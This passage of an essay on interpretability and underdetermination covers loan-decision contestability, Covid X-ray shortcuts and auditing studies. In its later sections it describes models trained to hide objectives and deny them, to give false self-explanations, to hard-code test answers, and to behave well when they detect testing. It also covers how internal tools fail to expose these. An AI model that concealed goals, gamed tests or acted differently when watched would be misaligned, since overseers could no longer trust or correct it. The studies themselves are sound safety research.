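The phrase fits that case better than it fits Liu and colleagues' experiment. Their assumption that a planet's next position depends only on its recent positions is compatible with countless laws of force, so most of what the network learned about gravity had to come from the data. (They did know the right answer when they chose the assumption, and scientists studying an unknown law wouldn't.)

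Work on causal inference makes a similar point. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that even an arbitrarily large network can't predict the effects of interventions from observations alone. Researchers can sometimes calculate an effect from the same observations if they add assumptions about the causal structure. For example, they might assume that a drug affects blood pressure and not the other way round, add any other assumptions the calculation needs, and then work out the size of the effect from the observations.

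Oh and Jin are therefore right that a claim about mechanisms needs a premise from outside, but Duhem thought much the same about every experiment in physics. The premise is a problem only if it is poorly supported or already contains most of the conclusion. Their point about detail is also correct, but it often doesn't matter. A doctor deciding whether to block the enzyme, for example, doesn't need a network that imitates its chemistry.

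### Associations and hypotheses

Some claims about the world require much weaker premises than claims about mechanisms. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that a suitable explanation of an accurate model can show which variables are associated. In their example, a researcher has a network that predicts Portuguese students' maths grades from many facts about them. She wants to know how maths grades vary with grades in Portuguese, so for each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions over students with roughly that grade. If the network is close to the best possible predictor, her result will be close to the true average.

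She can also estimate how far off she might be, but only by assuming that her training method has no systematic bias, an assumption she can't test. The estimate was fairly precise for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 out of 20, and poor outside that range, where there were few students. None of this shows that better Portuguese lessons would raise anybody's maths grade. She still has a justified belief about students, which Oh and Jin can accept because they don't count such regularities as structure.

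For mechanisms, Oh and Jin defend the weaker claim that an explanation can show how a phenomenon might work. Even then, they would take a description of a network seriously as a hypothesis only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis that scientists should test independently.

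Biologists have run such tests on networks trained on gene activity in millions of cells. Some researchers have used these networks' attention scores, which measure how strongly the network connects one gene with another, to infer which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared the scores with experiments that turned down one gene at a time. In the main test, attention and plain correlation between genes both had an AUROC of 0.70 for identifying which genes responded. Ranking genes by how much their activity varied from cell to cell gave 0.88, even though this ranking ignores which gene was turned down. Adding attention to simple measures like this one didn't improve the predictions.

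Kendiukhov notes that the test is imperfect, because a gene can respond without the altered gene regulating it directly. But *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result. The circuits it describes broadly matched known biology, including the order in which processes occur. They gave the correct direction of effects on individual genes only 56.4% of the time, little better than chance.

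These hypotheses did badly, but unlike a vague explanation of a network, they were precise enough for an experiment to count against them. The mathematicians who got a conjecture about knots from a network were more successful.

According to Beisbart, a scientist understands why something happened only if she has a broadly correct explanation that contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. She must also be justified in accepting it and able to use it to work out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Someone who only runs a network to predict a thunderstorm usually lacks such an explanation, because she can't tell whether the network's calculation contains one. A faithful account of the calculation in terms she could follow would let her tell, but she would still need evidence that the network's explanation of the thunderstorm was correct.

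Networks can supply part of an explanation even if nobody looks inside them. Beisbart discusses a study by Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), who used another kind of machine learning model, though he thinks a network could have done the same. Their model reproduced the observed rise in global temperature when they included human influences on the climate, but not when they left them out. This suggests that human activity is a cause, provided that the change in inputs didn't stand in for another cause missing from the model. Climate scientists could judge whether it did because they already knew a great deal about the climate.

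### What an explanation shows about one person's case

A rejected loan applicant also wants to establish something about the world, namely that she is a good risk. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines whether an explanation can give her grounds to overturn the decision. The paper counts a decision as mistaken if the bank would have decided differently had it known the true probability of repayment for people with her characteristics.

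Looking for conflicts between an explanation and common sense can reveal that a model has made a mistake without revealing which decision was wrong. Using German credit records, researchers found an applicant whom a model refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have accepted had she asked for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so something has gone wrong, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

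Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the same limit applies more generally. Even if the applicant's common sense is correct, a conflict with a counterfactual explanation, with LIME or with Anchors shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. (Anchors, which the inventors of LIME introduced in 2018, looks for a simple condition that is nearly always enough to fix the model's decision in similar cases.)

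One invented model, adapted from their counterexamples, shows why. Each loan applicant has a score equal to their true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve everyone who scores above 0.5. The bank's model wrongly estimates that the chance of repaying rises to 100% at a score of 0.5 and then falls.

| Score | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of repaying | 20% | 26% | 48% | 55% | 60% |
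| Model's estimate | 40% | 52% | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant with 0.20 that the bank would have accepted her with 0.26. She objects that people this similar should get the same decision. She is right, but the bank was correct to refuse her and would be wrong to approve someone with 0.26.

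For the applicant with a score of 0.60, LIME gives the score a negative weight because the model's estimates around him fall as scores rise. The estimates are wrong, since they should rise with the score, but the model's decisions about him and everyone near him are right. For the applicant with a score of 0.55, Anchors might report that any score from 0.26 to 0.74 is enough for approval. Anyone who knows that a score below 0.5 is reason enough to refuse will see the conflict. The model is wrong about people with a score of 0.48, but its decision about this applicant is right.

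So these explanations can't prove that a particular decision is wrong, but they can be evidence that it is. If two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, it must be wrong about exactly one of them. If there is no reason to suspect one decision more than the other, the refusal has a 50% chance of being the mistake, which seems a good reason for the bank to review it. But the two applicants may not deserve the same decision, because any rule with a cut-off separates some people who are almost identical. In this example, the bank should refuse someone with 0.49 and approve someone with 0.51.

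### What disagreement between models shows

Freiesleben and colleagues think that the applicant could learn more from the other models that the bank might have used. Suppose the bank's training procedure produces ten models, of which three approve her and seven refuse. If the correct decision is to approve, seven of the ten are wrong about her. If it is to refuse, three are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from this procedure has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general:

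chance of error ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The bank's own model is a random draw from the procedure, and the bank has no good reason to think it better than the others.
- The models used to estimate the shares are independent random draws from the same procedure, so nobody picked them with this applicant in mind.
- The bank's information about her contains no errors.

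Ten models also give only a rough estimate of the true shares, and the bound calculated from them is too low on average. If the procedure produced approvals and refusals equally often, the true bound would be 50%, but samples of ten models would give an average of about 38%.

The theorem's 30% applies to a model drawn at random, before anybody knows what it will decide, so it isn't the chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusing her is correct, the mistaken 30% are the models that would have approved her, and the bank's model isn't one of them. If approving her is correct, her refusal is a mistake. The seven-to-three vote doesn't by itself determine how likely each possibility is.

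The theorem shows that the bank's decision method is right about her at most about 70% of the time, which a reliabilist would count against the bank's justification. If the bank wants to be 90% sure before it turns someone away, it needs more evidence than the model's output. When the vote is unanimous, the theorem doesn't limit the method's accuracy, because the minimum error rate it gives is zero.

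Freiesleben and colleagues recommend two other kinds of evidence, both about the applicant rather than the model. She might show that the bank's records are wrong, perhaps because they include the debts of someone with the same name. If the model approves her after the bank corrects them, a bank that still trusts its model has to admit that the refusal was a mistake. Or she might supply facts that the model doesn't use, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of the essay. These facts are harder to weigh, because the bank usually has no model that includes them.

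### What European law may already require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means and to express their point of view. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about credit scores. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people arguably already have these rights under the regulation:

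- to see the information about them that the decision used, so that they can correct it
- to try a limited number of other inputs on the model
- to learn how far equally well-supported models disagree about them
- to submit further evidence.

The right to learn about disagreement looks the least secure. It depends on reading the right to an explanation as covering uncertainty, and on a recital that calls for suitable statistical procedures and a low risk of error. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create binding duties on their own. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) also points out that neither the regulation nor its official guidelines specify the content or form of the rights to contest and to an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that banks would object to the cost of training several models, all of which would have to be fair, and to the risk of exposing trade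 secrets. They reply that if a company can't support people in contesting its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

The EU's AI Act may offer another route, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to meet accuracy standards. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that accuracy matters for individuals as well as overall, and that conflicting predictions from good models are a suitable way to measure individual accuracy. Auditors might be able to run this check, so an applicant wouldn't have to discover the disagreement herself after a refusal.

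## Whether inspecting models can decide between those that behave alike

Suppose an engineer inspects the bank's two neural networks, which gave identical results for every old loan, and finds that one relies on how long applicants have held their jobs and the other on their savings. Since the bank now opens savings accounts for anybody, she can predict which new applicants the networks will disagree about before running either network on them. If she also has reason to think that steady work, rather than savings, leads people to repay loans, she can choose the network that relies on job length without waiting to see who repays.

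This is the best case for thinking that reducing opacity also reduces underdetermination:

1. Two models with the same test record can rely on different features.
2. The features a model relies on affect how it will treat new cases.
3. So someone who finds out what each model relies on can often predict where they will disagree.
4. If she also knows which features will remain good guides, she has a reason to prefer one model, even though the test records favour neither.

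In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that developers treat interpretation as a kind of testing, which they hope will catch models that give the right output for a bad reason. They say this requires claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behaviour, and they think many current claims fall short.

The engineer could also have discovered the disagreement without inspecting the networks, by running both on invented applicants who have one feature but not the other. Inspection is therefore most valuable when it reveals something that the engineer would have missed with such tests, or would have taken much longer to find.

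### Letters on an X-ray

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what such networks relied on. Like the earlier groups, they took images of patients with and without the disease from different sources. The 408 with Covid-19 came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 without it from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the labels perfectly.

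The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection. The researchers checked some other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, and it persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 in the image.

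The researchers could discover the drop without looking inside a network, but it didn't show what the networks were using. To find out, they made saliency maps with a method that averages integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side of the patient is which. These markers looked different in the two sources.

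Highlighting a marker doesn't show what would happen if the marker changed, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an image with Covid-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's odds of disease by about a million for the image without Covid-19, and divided them by about 280 for the other. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect on the first image and none on the second. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the Covid-19 images, also raised the odds sharply.

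The maps and the swaps showed that the networks used the markers. They would have shown the same thing if a letter in the corner of an X-ray were a real sign of Covid-19, and ruling that out took a little medical knowledge. The maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which are harder to judge. DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious of these because radiologists don't routinely use them to look for Covid-19. That is a weaker reason, since a network might have found a sign that radiologists had overlooked.

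Testing at new hospitals can miss a shortcut too. The researchers found that networks can identify a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If Covid-19 were more common among men in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut without its score falling. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that hospitals shouldn't rely on external tests alone.

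### Predicting behaviour from attention

DeGrave and colleagues used inspection to explain a failure they had already seen. Predicting a failure from familiar cases alone would be more useful. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained each one to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using examples that fitted two different rules. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to come after its partner. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". Only the counting rule accepts "))((", and the training examples included no strings of that kind.

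All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 models followed the counting rule every time and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Many others fell in between. In some cases, changing only the random seed moved a model almost all the way from one rule to the other.

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, parts of a transformer that assign a weight to each position in the input and draw more information from positions with higher weights. A position breaks the nesting rule if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated positions that break the rule from those that don't in at least 80% of the familiar strings with both kinds of position.

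Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule for most of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had the head, so its absence was less informative than its presence.

Predicting behaviour from training settings alone, such as the number of layers, was simpler and usually more accurate. On models that Li and colleagues had set aside, the settings gave an AUROC of 0.95, while the presence of the head gave 0.85. The head predicted behaviour better only for models trained with settings that were missing from the sample, where it scored 0.73 and the settings scored 0.54. So inspection helped most when there was no record of similarly trained models.

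The models didn't always use these heads to apply the rule. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, models with one type of rule-tracking head followed the nesting rule less often, but models with another type followed it more often. The second type had been working against the rule that its presence predicted. The researchers also studied 79 models that turn English statements into questions. A similar kind of head predicted which grammatical rule these models would follow, with an AUROC of 0.76, but disabling it made almost no difference.

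Someone choosing between models doesn't need to know how they work if she has a reliable sign of how they will behave. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to how well painkillers work. But people learn that a sign is reliable by checking it against models whose behaviour they already know. Li and colleagues could do this because they had hundreds of small models, knew both rules in advance and could write strings on which the rules disagree. Anyone who has those strings can find out which rule a model follows more quickly and accurately by running it on them than by studying its attention.

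### Looking for hidden behaviour

Inspection should have more of an advantage when nobody knows which cases to test. A language model might behave well in every ordinary test and still have an objective that its developers don't know about. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have such an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access to a model contributes, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

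In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

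With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings for the first to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference for models that had learned it from example conversations. When models were trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour, these tools made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model.

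Inspecting internals sometimes led the agent to an idea it would otherwise have missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into features that people can often label, revealed features about AI governance, and the agent then succeeded in eight of 16 runs. Two of the tools that only sample more text led to success in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence.

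In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how much an investigator could learn just by asking a model. They trained 720 small language models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows how often the agent was right, with each figure uncertain by about two points.

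| Model's own explanation | Ten decisions only | Also asking the model why | Also the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None trained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Truthful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

The best internal tool was a refined form of the gradients used in saliency maps. Sparse autoencoders and the other tools did not reliably help. Asking the model was better than any internal tool when its explanations were truthful, but worse than not asking when they were false. In the two groups without truthful explanations, the gradient tool partly made up for a shortage of evidence about behaviour, since its advantage rose to about ten points when the agent saw only three decisions and shrank as the agent saw more.

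Researchers had planted all the behaviours in these results, and narrow training of that kind can leave unusual traces inside a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied oddities that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 tries when describing a short piece of code that picks a random number. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 tries.

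An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier audits, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter the internals, because using one comes close to running the experiment, so their result counts only against tools that read a model's activity.

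Intervening is not reliably better. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports on audits of clinical models with planted biases. Three tools that use a model's internals helped an auditing agent find a racial bias. But steering, which alters a model's activity to change its output, made the agent less successful at finding an age bias.

### Testing where the candidates disagree

Instead of looking inside the candidates, developers can look for cases that separate them. D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests did this when pixelated photographs exposed differences between copies of a network that ordinary photographs had hidden. But a stress test only checks for weaknesses that somebody thought of. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose a more systematic search:

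1. List every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Among the changes that the researcher is able to make, find the cheapest one for which at least two candidates predict different results. The cost depends on how many things the change alters, and how much each costs to alter.
3. Make the change to the real system and observe the result.
4. Discard every candidate that predicted something else.
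5. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree about every change within a chosen cost limit.

If the original list included the true candidate, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the effect of every change within the limit. The researcher can tell when to stop without knowing which candidate is true.

Suppose the engineer knows that a network lends by one of four rules: it requires a long-held job, a savings account, either, or both. She starts with an old customer who has both, and enters the same customer without the savings account. The network still lends, which rules out "savings" and "both". She then restores the savings account and removes the long-held job. If the network refuses, it follows the job rule, and if it lends, it follows the "either" rule. No method could guarantee an answer in fewer than two tests, because a single yes or no can't distinguish four possibilities.

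These tests take seconds and don't require her to look at the network's weights. They identify the rule that the network follows, but that may not be the rule that predicts repayment. To find out whether it is, the bank still has to lend to people who have one feature without the other.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that more records of the same kind can't replace such tests. Suppose two candidates fit all the records but disagree about some share of the possible changes. Any method that learns only from those records will, in the worst case, be wrong about at least half of that share. The job and savings rules disagree about everyone who has exactly one of the two features, so the worst-case error for these people is at least 50%, however many old loans the bank has.

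They also tried the procedure on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, where ink colour was correlated with digit size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from those based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

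The procedure's main weakness is its list of candidates. In one experiment, some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate description relied on. The procedure could still finish normally and issue a false guarantee. Trying 20 more random changes exposed 69% of these false guarantees, so this check is worth making.

Inspection could help by suggesting a correct explanation that researchers had not considered, as the saliency maps did when they drew attention to the laterality markers. There is still little evidence that newer tools do this well. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool for inspecting a language model's internals had suggested why the model behaved oddly. In one, the model answered an English question in Russian because of faulty training examples. They found that Claude Opus could guess the explanation in all four cases from a description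 of the behaviour alone.

### Knowing which difference matters

Evidence from inside a model can also be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words and want to know whether the model assumes that doctors are men. In their texts, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could therefore be detecting doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men, which wouldn't.

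To find out, the researchers need sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs. Sentences about female doctors would also help reveal a bias in the translations, without anyone inspecting the neuron. More generally, several explanations of the same network can pass the same tests, so an inspector may have to choose between explanations before she can use one to choose between models.

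Choosing between two models takes knowledge from outside them, even when we have a correct account of both. Oh and Jin argue the same of claims about mechanisms. Inspection lets people apply such knowledge. A radiologist who knows that letters aren't symptoms could use that knowledge only after someone told her that the network was reading them.

### When no feasible test separates the candidates

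If two models never disagree, it doesn't matter which one people trust. The harder cases are models that disagree only on inputs nobody can find or create.

Suppose a network treats one applicant in a million unfairly because of a rare combination of features. If a bank tests it on 10,000 random applicants, there is about a 1% chance that any of them will have that combination. An engineer who found the rule inside the network could immediately write a test case that triggers it.

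The task is even harder if a language model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. For a model that recognises tests, the equivalent of the magnet would be a test that it can't distinguish from real use, which developers may be unable to create. They might instead alter the model's internals to suppress whatever detects tests, but they would then need evidence that they had suppressed the right thing.

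People most need internal tools in such cases, but are also least able to check them. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers already use these tools to check whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, usually with caveats about how far to trust the results. They consider it a bad sign that the tools failed on questions whose answers could be checked. Questions whose answers can't be checked may be different, since a hidden objective could leave clearer traces than a mistake about a random number. For now, a worrying result is a good reason to investigate further, but a reassuring one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

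If the bank can't find out which of its two networks is more reliable, it can still avoid automated decisions on applicants the networks disagree about, and a loan officer can ask those applicants for more evidence.
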